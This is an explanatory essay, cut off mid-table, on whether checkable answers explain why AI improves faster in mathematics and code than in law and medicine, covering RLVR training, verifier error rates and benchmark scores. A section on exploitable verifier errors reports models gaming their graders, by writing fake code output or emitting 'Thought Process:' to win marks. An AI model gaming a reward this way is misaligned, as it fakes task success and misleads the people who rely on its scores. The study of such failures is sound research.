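# Do checkable answers explain why AI gains expertise faster in some fields than in others?

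## The hypothesis and the terms it depends on

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Developers now train and test them on expert work such as proving theorems, writing software, diagnosing illness and drafting legal arguments. Progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming. It is harder to establish whether law and clinical medicine have lagged, by how much, and why.

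The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which over 100 experts contributed, describes how AI's abilities vary across tasks. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a gold-medal score, while leading systems still often failed to count the objects in a picture. In medicine, models diagnosed more accurately than physicians in some simulated settings but lacked the consistency that real clinics need.

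Researchers call such a profile "jagged". *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), by the policy researcher Helen Toner, traces the word to a study Ethan Mollick co-authored. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring jaggedness by subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, or 1.99 standard deviations above. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 standard deviations above the human average on AIME and 0.47 above on ARC-AGI-1, so the gap between the two skills shrank from about 3 standard deviations to 1.8. Morris and colleagues offer this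 only as a worked example. A program can mark both tests, so a lack of checkable answers does not explain the older model's weaker result on the puzzles.

AI has also improved in the slower fields. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, drew more than 6,000 text-based work tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Any explanation therefore has to account for why AI improves faster in some fields than in others, even though it is improving in most of them.

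### Two statements of the hypothesis

The hypothesis is that AI gains expertise faster in fields where a program can check its answers. A model can practise mathematics on its own because a program can check whether each answer is right, but no program can do that for a closing argument or a plan of care.

Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability* (November 2025), reaches this view through a comparison with earlier computing. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), has since moved to its rival. In the 1980s, he argues, the best guide to whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could write down the procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Neural networks do not need the procedure. They need an objective, and training then searches for a network that meets it. The best guide is now whether a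 system can practise the task, which requires an environment with three properties:

- It is resettable: the system can start a new attempt.
- It is efficient: the system can make a great many attempts.
- It is rewardable: some automated process can score each attempt.

AI improves rapidly at tasks that meet these conditions, such as mathematics and code, and may surpass top experts. It improves more slowly at creative and strategic tasks, and at tasks that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense. Karpathy thinks that for these slower tasks, developers must rely on imitation or hope that skills learned on other tasks carry over. He does not name law or medicine, although both fit this description.

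Four months earlier the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), had put the idea more strongly. His starting point is that solving and checking can differ greatly in cost. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. With an essay the balance tips the other way, since verifying every factual statement may take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

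- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at once.
- Low noise: the mark follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by quality. Most benchmarks only pass or fail an answer, but Wei points out that averaging over many examples turns pass-or-fail marks into a graded score.

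"Proportional" is too strong a word, since Wei offers no unit for measuring verifiability. It is safer to read the law as a ranking: the better a task meets the five conditions, the sooner AI will master it. The two lists also differ in ways that matter for professional work. Of Wei's conditions, law and much of clinical management most plainly fail the first, agreement about what counts as good. Karpathy's first condition, the fresh start, is not on Wei's list. Real practice fails that too, because no doctor can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

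Neither version has to be the full explanation. Toner lists the difference between easy and hard verification as the first of several causes of unevenness. The others are whether the relevant context can be put into a form the model can read, whether anyone in the setting is trying to trick the system, and how much of the work is physical. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, has since amended his formula to "verifiable" plus "labs care".

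### Formal is not the same as checkable

People often conflate two properties when they explain why mathematics is different. A field is formalizable if exact symbols and rules can express its problems and its valid steps. An answer is verifiable if a program can reliably decide, with little computation, whether it is correct by matching a stored answer, running tests or checking a proof. Mathematics has both properties to a high degree, so it is easy to miss that one can occur without the other.

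A long proof is formal but may still be slow to check. If it is written in the language of a proof assistant, a program can check each step. Most proofs are written in prose, so a skilled reader has to work through them. Developers increasingly give that job to other models, with imperfect results. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares six models with human graders on competition-level proofs. The smaller open models were up to about 10% less accurate than the frontier models and up to about 25% less consistent. A laboratory result, by contrast, can be easy to check without being formal. Chemists don't derive a new compound's melting point from its formula by exact rules, but they can measure it, and once the value is recorded a program can mark any guess against it. A tax computation is partly formal. Software can verify the arithmetic, which follows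 exact rules, but two accountants may disagree about whether a given dinner was a business expense.

Whether an answer is checkable also depends on what the checker already has. Kim observes in *Rethinking Verifiability* that competition mathematics, the standard example of a checkable field, is hardly verifiable without the answer key. Checking a solution is then almost as hard as finding one. Wei notes that people can improve verifiability by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests. Verifiability is therefore a property of a question together with its key, and only loosely of a whole field. For example, with a key, a multiple-choice question from a medical licensing exam is as easy to mark as an arithmetic problem.

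Sometimes an answer can be partly checked. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out that in many domains a critic can give a short, checkable demonstration that an answer is wrong even when nobody can confirm that all of it is right. For example, showing one false step is enough to invalidate a proof. Subjective evaluation does not allow this kind of check, and legal argument allows it only in places, since a critic can demonstrate that a citation is fabricated but not that an analogy is unpersuasive.

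Placing the main kinds of expert work on both scales gives roughly the following.

| Work | How formal it is | How checkable its answers are |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Almost entirely | High for a short answer with a key or a machine-readable proof; lower for a proof in prose |
| Coding | The program is formal; the client's wishes often are not | High where tests cover the required behaviour; low for clarity and good design |
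| Physics | Largely, once someone has chosen how to model the situation | High for a calculated value with a key; slow and costly where only an experiment can decide |
| Diagnosis | Partly; some diseases have exact criteria | High where a biopsy or the later course of the illness settled the case; low elsewhere |
| Treatment choice | Slightly; doses and some guidelines follow rules | Low; outcomes arrive late, and nobody sees what the other treatment would have done |
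| Legal argument | Slightly; deadlines and tax arithmetic follow rules | Low; a program can confirm that a cited case exists but not that the argument is sound |

Different qualities of a single piece of work can rate differently on the scales, as coding shows. Karpathy complained in his 2026 talk that model-written code often runs correctly but is bloated and brittle, and he guessed that training includes no adequate reward for elegance. The bottom of the table mixes two obstacles. The diet question in Wei's example has a true answer that could be found with enough money and time. Much of law and some of clinical management are judgment-heavy in the stricter sense that qualified experts can defend different answers to the same case, and more spending on checks does not remove that kind of disagreement.

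### How models gain expertise and use it

The hypothesis concerns a stage of training that comes after pretraining. In pretraining, developers show a network billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal settings, called weights, so that it predicts the text better. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. "Scale" means the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computation, which developers usually increase together. Tenfold more computation has tended to improve performance by a predictable amount, and this has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, although Bengio and colleagues stress that it is an observed regularity which may break down. Pretraining needs no verifier because the text itself supplies the target, so a model can learn from a court judgment in the same way as from an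 algebra textbook.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example answers to imitate, such as specialists' reports on X-rays. The model gets no reward for its own attempts. When a stronger model wrote the examples, the procedure is called distillation. It can require few examples. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000. A small model can thus acquire mathematical skill by imitating a model that learned through rewarded attempts.

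Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, favouring those that score well. The program or model that scores them is the verifier. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples answers to a problem, a program compares each with an answer key or runs tests on it, and the update makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) describes RLVR as the major new stage added that year to pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy adds that models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back and forth over them without being shown how.

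When no program can mark an answer, developers can ask people which of several responses they prefer and train a reward model to predict such preferences. The reward model then scores each whole response without a correct answer to compare it against. Kim describes the reward model as an approximation to a human marker, needed because human marking is expensive, whereas the program in RLVR uses the answer key to reproduce the human verdict exactly. The program checks only the final answer, so it will also accept a correct number that the model reached by a bad argument. A method between these two is to have a model score an open-ended answer against a rubric, which is a list of expert-written criteria, each worth some points.

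Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. One way to use it is a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it replies. Bengio and colleagues give a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. Without a chain of thought, a model answered with a sugar cube and gave arguments for it. With one, the model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and answered with the coffee bean. Another way is to sample many answers and take a vote, or have a verifier pick the best. The model usually has no answer key at this stage, so it has to rely on what Kim calls a learned proxy verifier, some internal means of detecting when a line of reasoning has gone wrong. Much of the hypothesis depends on whether a proxy learned on equations also works on case histories,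 which is an open question.

### Four claims that evidence can test

The hypothesis, as Karpathy and Wei state it, is too broad for any single experiment to refute. It consists of four claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

The training claim is that fields with checkable answers gain more from RLVR than other fields gain from the substitutes available to them. A fair test needs the same starting model and a similar amount of training on each side. The claim would be weaker if rubrics or reward models improved open-ended legal and clinical work as much as answer-checking improves mathematics. It would also be weaker if a verifier that marked answers at random produced most of the benefit, because the accuracy of the marks would then matter little. Large gains from RLVR on medical exam questions would support checkability as the cause and weaken the idea that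 medicine itself resists this kind of training.

The transfer claim is that the gains stay in checkable fields, where transfer means improvement in one field that comes from training in another. A model would be evidence against the claim if it improved on open-ended legal or clinical tasks after training only on mathematics and code, with no legal or medical examples. Karpathy's version allows for this, since he treats generalization as unreliable but does not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree on whether the gains in reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming. Most of the evidence comes from those two fields, and Bengio and colleagues say more trials are needed in legal and scientific reasoning. Morris and colleagues suggest that both RLVR and supervised fine-tuning may make models more jagged, but they have not tested this.

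The scaling claim is that judgment-heavy fields gain less from larger models and from longer thinking than fields with checkable answers do. Similar gains in both kinds of field would count against it, as long as neither test was already close to its maximum score. The claim about longer thinking follows from the hypothesis if models learn to think usefully by practising against a verifier. The claim about larger models does not follow as easily, because pretraining uses no verifier. If judgment-heavy fields also gained less from larger models, the cause would probably be something else, perhaps a shortage of good text. Models also fail questions for different reasons. A question is knowledge-bound if the model lacks a fact it needs, and reasoning-bound if the model has the facts but does not combine them. Longer thinking should help mostly with reasoning-bound questions in any field, so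 a medical test full of rare drug interactions could make medicine seem to gain little from longer thinking when the test only requires recall.

The last is the ability claim, that the gap lies in what models can do and not merely in how people measure it. Suppose a legal test uses one lawyer's answers as its key, and other qualified lawyers independently give the same answer in 80 of 100 cases. A model as good as those lawyers would score about 80. That is 18 points below a score of 98 in mathematics, but the difference may not reflect any difference in skill. Every test has a measurement ceiling, the highest score a faultless model could get given the errors and disagreements in the reference answers. This ceiling is lower where experts agree less.

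Wei's evidence for his law has this problem. He observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But if hard-to-mark tasks seldom become benchmarks, the list of solved benchmarks would consist of checkable tasks even if models had improved at the same pace everywhere. Bengio and colleagues report scores above 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. That score pools the subjects, so it could hide a weaker result in law, and questions with agreed answers leave out much of what makes legal work difficult. In a better test, experts would compare open-ended work by models with work by practising lawyers and doctors, without knowing which was which. If models did as well against these professionals as they do against mathematicians, the ability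 claim would be false.

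## Theory: why a checkable answer should help training

The training claim needs a reason why a model should learn more from a program that marks its answers than from a reader's opinion or a set of good examples. Wei's explanation is that a network learns most when developers can adjust its weights many times and each adjustment carries a lot of information about what works. Fast, accurate marking provides both. A numerical example of one adjustment shows what the marks do and how much is lost when some of them are wrong.

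### One step of training

The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, credits the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making it popular. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into four parts. The model samples a group of answers to one question, and the verifier scores each of them. The training program then turns each score into an "advantage", a measure of how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group. Last, it changes the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

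Suppose the model gives 8 answers and 2 are correct. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The formula is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the training step moves probability from the wrong answers to the right ones. The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. With 7 correct answers out of 8, each correct one would get only +0.38 and the single mistake would get −2.65.

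If all eight answers in a group are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group, however good the verifier is. A model that solves a question once in 100 attempts will produce eight wrong answers in 92% of its groups, compared with 10% for a model that solves it once in four. A checkable question is therefore of little use for training until the model can sometimes answer it correctly.

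### What wrong marks cost

Verifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive accepts a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one, for example "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and b the probability that it rejects a right one. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong answer earns a. The gap between them, which is what the model learns from, is:

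(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same relation in a slightly different form. The gap is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that decides by coin toss.

Take a = b = 0.3, with half of the model's answers correct. The gap is 0.4. The verifier accepts 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 of the answers, so the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, the same as with a perfect verifier. The signal has shrunk to 0.4 of its size and the noise has not shrunk at all. Averaging over n samples reduces noise by a factor of √n, so recovering the original ratio of signal to noise takes 1 / 0.4² = 6.25 times as many samples. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

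| Error rate (a = b) | Reward gap | Samples needed, relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |

Real verifiers fall well inside this range. Gupta and Joshi report measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With half the answers correct, those rates would multiply the number of samples needed by about 1.2 for the rules and about 4 for the model. The extra samples would take a lot of computing power, but a developer with enough of it could generate them.

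Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the whole course of training. In their equations, the model eventually reaches full accuracy with any gap above zero, and marking errors only affect how long this takes. If the gap is below zero, wrong answers take over. They also trained a small model to write Python, using marks they had deliberately corrupted. As predicted, its accuracy rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative.

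When right answers are rare, a verifier does more harm by accepting wrong answers (false positives) than by rejecting right ones (false negatives). Suppose 1 answer in 100 is right. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones will approve about 11 of every 100 answers, and about 10 of those will be wrong. A verifier that rejects every wrong answer and 10% of right ones will approve only right answers. Yet both have the same gap, 0.9, between the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. This may explain why false positives did more damage at the same gap in the experiments of Rad and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi report them. With a gap of 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 when the marking had no errors.

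All of this assumes that the verifier's errors are random. Cai and colleagues explicitly assume that the chance of a wrong mark depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the question or the model's wording, but this often isn't true of real verifiers.

### Training on deliberately corrupted marks

Several research teams have deliberately corrupted the marks to see how closely training follows the formula. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 8B model on 374 short Python problems. In their main series, they inverted all the test results in a group of answers with probability p. Inverting a group reverses all its advantages, so the average push falls to 1 − 2p of its clean value, which is the reward gap for a = b = p. They then tested the model on 90 other problems with accurate marks. The model trained without inversions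 scored 0.890. The score fell by at most 1 percentage point with up to 20% of groups inverted, by 2 points at 30%, and substantially from 40% upwards.

This fits the table, where the number of points lost rises steeply between 0.3 and 0.4, the range in which a run of fixed length would start to fall short. The evidence is imprecise, though, as the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The formula also fails to predict some results. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which an Alibaba model still reached 72% on MATH-500 with the marks inverted on 40% of questions, against 76% with clean marks. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

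Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, but a wrong answer key repeats the same error every time. On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer, so b = 1 and the gap is −a. Training on that question pushes the model towards the mistake in the key, and the overall outcome depends on whether enough other questions have correct keys.

Earlier researchers had reported that models learned almost as well from answer keys that were 100% wrong as from correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked those keys and excluded 16.4% of them, mainly because the supposedly wrong answers were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, scored 8.5 to 10 points lower when trained on the remaining 12,769 problems than when trained on correct keys. The loss grew steadily with the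 share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) likewise found that most results stayed close to those from correct keys when up to 30% of the keys were replaced with the model's own most frequent wrong answer.

Two of Zhu and Kang's results don't fit the formula well. According to the formula, training on entirely wrong answer keys should have made the model worse, but it did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Training on random numbers as keys should have made the model drift in no particular direction, because almost no answer would match them, but accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model.

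Their last experiment is the closest to professional work. They took 600 examples from a dataset for turning English questions into database queries, a task in which ordinary language is often ambiguous, and found errors in 372 of the human-written answers. The five models were 5 to 12% less accurate when trained on the original answers than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

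In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random marking errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer. They trained two small models on sums with several decimals, for which they could always compute the true answer. With error-free marking, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy.

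They then built a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and continued to do mostly correct arithmetic. Since nearly every answer earned full marks, comparing answers within a group gave no further training signal, and accuracy levelled off lower. When the word was "python", the models learned to write something that looked like Python code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The results differed because polite openings go with correct working, whereas pretending to run code replaces it.

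The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues made a verifier accept answers within a certain distance of the true value, then halved the range so that it accepted errors on only one side. The halved version made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse model, apparently because it pushed the answers steadily in one direction. Rejecting correct answers did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese and kept improving.

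Ordinary verifiers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which a language model judged the answers. Eventually 94% of the answers were the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. More samples can't fix this, because each one reinforces the trick. In a field without answer keys, a model judge is therefore more dangerous than its error rate suggests.

### Is checking easier than solving?

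The case for verifiers also rests on the idea that checking an answer takes less work than finding one. In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Where checking is easier than solving, a developer can use computing power to find better answers by guessing and checking. Wei gives the example of Google's AlphaEvolve, which did this for problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of unit size.

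One objection is that checking an answer can be harder than producing one. A program that halts, or eventually finishes, can be written in one line, but no program can decide for every possible program whether it halts. Similarly, a computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but confirming that a given number is the product of exactly two primes may require factoring it.

The usual reply is that these examples compare making one convenient object with judging every possible object. A checker doesn't have to judge every object, and can return a program that is impossible to follow and ask for a proof that it halts or for another program that obviously does. For a yes-or-no problem, checking is never formally harder than solving, because a checker who can solve the problem can ignore the proof and solve it.

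The reply works less well against an adversary who searches for whatever the marker will miss. A reviewer certifying that software is secure has to rule out every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. Defenders of the asymmetry answer that a second reviewer can point to a specific flaw, which is then easy to confirm. Critics respond that fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none remain. They add that people would mostly miss flaws that are hard to recognise, so seldom noticing any is weak evidence that they are rare.

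In reinforcement learning, this pressure arises without an adversary. GRPO makes whatever the verifier accepts more likely, so training also reinforces bad outputs that the verifier accepts by mistake, as happened in the "python" run. With an answer key, far fewer bad outputs can pass. A legal memorandum has no key, so its verifier has to handle any text the model might produce. This is a stronger argument for the hypothesis than the general claim that checking is easy.

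### New ability or greater reliability

A training step can reward only answers the model has sampled. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but a correct answer may be so rare that the model never samples it during training. RLVR might therefore do little more than make a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

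Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Across mathematics, coding and visual problems, the trained models did better at k = 1, but the untrained base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Distillation, by contrast, extended what a model could solve, because the teacher supplied reasoning that the student had never sampled.

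With so many attempts, a base model might reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and by that measure a trained model beat its base at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they solved in one benchmark. The base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Luck therefore can't explain much of the result on that benchmark, though 25 problems is a small sample.

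*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes a better objection, that pass@256 shows only the net change. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model had solved. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a trillion-weight model, the two effects came one after the other. Pass@1,024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to climb.

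The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model has already learned. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Fine-tuning the model first on correct solutions to the same questions raised pass@32, but the reinforcement learning that followed slightly lowered it. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills into new strategies, provided the model has already mastered the component skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that its model needed prior practice at combining skills as well, because it learned to chain three to five algebra problems together only if its earlier training had included chains of two.

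*KARL* (2026) reports a larger gain for a model that searches for information over many steps. After training, the model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts is low, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed far more to catch up. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) adds that a model may score better just because it has learned to finish within the permitted length. The paper counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong, and it concludes that such gains are rare.

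On balance, RLVR as developers usually run it mostly makes models more reliable, and it adds some new ability when the training is early, long or well chosen. That would still be enough to produce a large gap between fields. A patient gets one treatment plan and a court gets one brief, so a model that gives a good answer once in 256 attempts is of little use unless someone can recognise that answer. Raising pass@1 towards the base model's pass@256 would therefore help a great deal in law and medicine, but the hypothesis implies that developers can do this mainly in fields where answers are checkable.

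It is less clear whether the model also gets better at judging its own work, the skill that would help in other fields. Kim expects it to, because noticing a mistake and backtracking earns more reward. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the gains in arithmetic came from changes in the final output, not in how the model internally represents errors.

### Rewards that carry no information

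If RLVR mainly brings out existing ability, the marks might hardly matter. The most striking evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Gupta and Joshi report that its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the marks were correct. Random rewards have a gap of zero, so the formula predicts no systematic improvement.

The effect has not generalized well. Models from other families improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the MATH-500 experiment and again found gains for the Qwen model and little benefit or harm for a Llama model. It attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the test problems were probably in the training text. Gupta and Joshi report that when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce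 the rest 55% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama.

Contamination may not fully explain the results. Shao and colleagues point instead to a rule in GRPO that limits how far each step can change the model, and argue that it amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings as conflicting, and the mechanism is still disputed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that if a model is already capable of a useful behaviour, a prompt can draw it out and some random updates then happen to reinforce it.

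Training with random rewards can raise a model's score on an old benchmark, even though the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. This is more a reason for caution about the evidence than a refutation of the claim that checkable answers help training. According to Gupta and Joshi, 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so much of what researchers believe about RLVR is based on models that may be unusual.

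### What follows for fields where experts disagree

Disagreement among experts can affect training in several ways, and the theory predicts a different result for each. Suppose first that every case has a best answer and that each doctor independently departs from it 20% of the time. If a different doctor marks each attempt, then a = b = 0.2, and the model can still learn but needs about 2.8 times as many samples. How often experts actually disagree has to be measured.

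The problem is worse if one doctor writes the answer key and the program reuses it, because her errors then recur every time the case comes up. If they follow a pattern, such as a preference for early surgery, the model can learn it, and it will look like expertise on any test that she also marked.

In a judgment-heavy field there may be no best answer, in which case a and b are undefined. Suppose 60% of lawyers would advise a client to settle, 40% would advise going to trial, and none would advise ignoring the claim. If a randomly chosen lawyer marks each answer, the three options earn 0.6, 0.4 and 0 on average. Training should quickly eliminate the advice that no lawyer would give, then move slowly towards settling until the model recommends it every time. If the verifier accepted both defensible answers, the analysis by Rad and colleagues suggests that the one the model already favoured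 would gradually crowd out the other. In either case the model would learn to avoid indefensible advice but would lose the profession's range of opinion.

The theory therefore allows for training to work where experts disagree. It predicts that random disagreement will slow learning, a fixed answer key will bias it, and a judge whose weaknesses the model can find will cause serious trouble. The equations can't show how common such weaknesses are in legal and clinical marking, or whether pretraining has given models enough legal and clinical skill for training to bring out. They also cover only the questions a model practises on, so they can't show whether skill gained in mathematics will carry over to diagnosis.

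## Benchmark records: which fields gained, and when

If checkable answers speed up training, scores in mathematics and code should have risen faster than scores in medicine and law once developers began training models heavily against verifiers. This shift came in late 2024 with the first reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought. Comparing scores from before and after that date gives a first test of the hypothesis.

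### Comparing gains in odds

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing fields that start from different levels. A model that goes from 90% to 95% has halved its mistakes, while one that goes from 40% to 60% has removed only a third of them, yet the second model gained four times as many points. The odds of a right answer, meaning the share right divided by the share wrong, allow a fairer comparison:

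odds = p / (1 − p)

The first model improved from 90% to 95%, which raised its odds from 9 to 19, a factor of 2.1. The second improved from 40% to 60%, which raised its odds from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25. Measured by odds, the two improvements are almost the same size.

The case for using odds comes from the Rasch model, which test designers use to compare exams of different difficulty. In that model, a given increase in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. Benchmarks mix hard and easy questions, so the rule holds only roughly for a total score. Lucky guesses distort the odds at the bottom of the scale, and errors in the answer key distort them at the top. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores only 95%, or odds of 19 to 1.

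### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the GPT-3.5 models behind the first version of ChatGPT. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists both models' results on several dozen exams and benchmarks. OpenAI did not train the models specifically for the exams. It also ran each exam without the questions it had found in the training text, and reported the lower of the two scores. The last column below converts the gains into odds.

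| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 53% | 75% | 2.7 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% | 2.7 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 24 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 2.25 |
| AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics contests | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 57.1% | 92.0% | 8.6 |
| HumanEval, short Python functions | 48.1% | 67.0% | 2.2 |
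| LeetCode programming exercises, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 | 7.5 |
| LeetCode programming exercises, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 | 3.2 |

Each AMC paper has 25 five-option questions worth six points each, so GPT-3.5's scores of 36 and 30 correspond to 11 right answers across the two papers, and GPT-4's 30 and 60 correspond to 15. Random guessing would produce about 10. A difference of four answers in 50 could easily be luck.

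Medicine therefore gained more than contest mathematics, but less than school mathematics and the easier programming exercises. The GSM8K figure overstates GPT-4's ability, because OpenAI had put some of that benchmark's training questions into the pretraining data. GPT-4 barely improved on harder coding. It solved 3 of the 45 hard LeetCode exercises, up from none, and both models ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), by contrast, reports gains of over 30 percentage points on professional-level medical questions, taken from official practice material for the US medical licensing exam.

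In law, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers, and GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI put these scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no documented source for the 90th percentile, but it matched a chart for the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Comparing GPT-4 with other groups gave these estimated percentiles:

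| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
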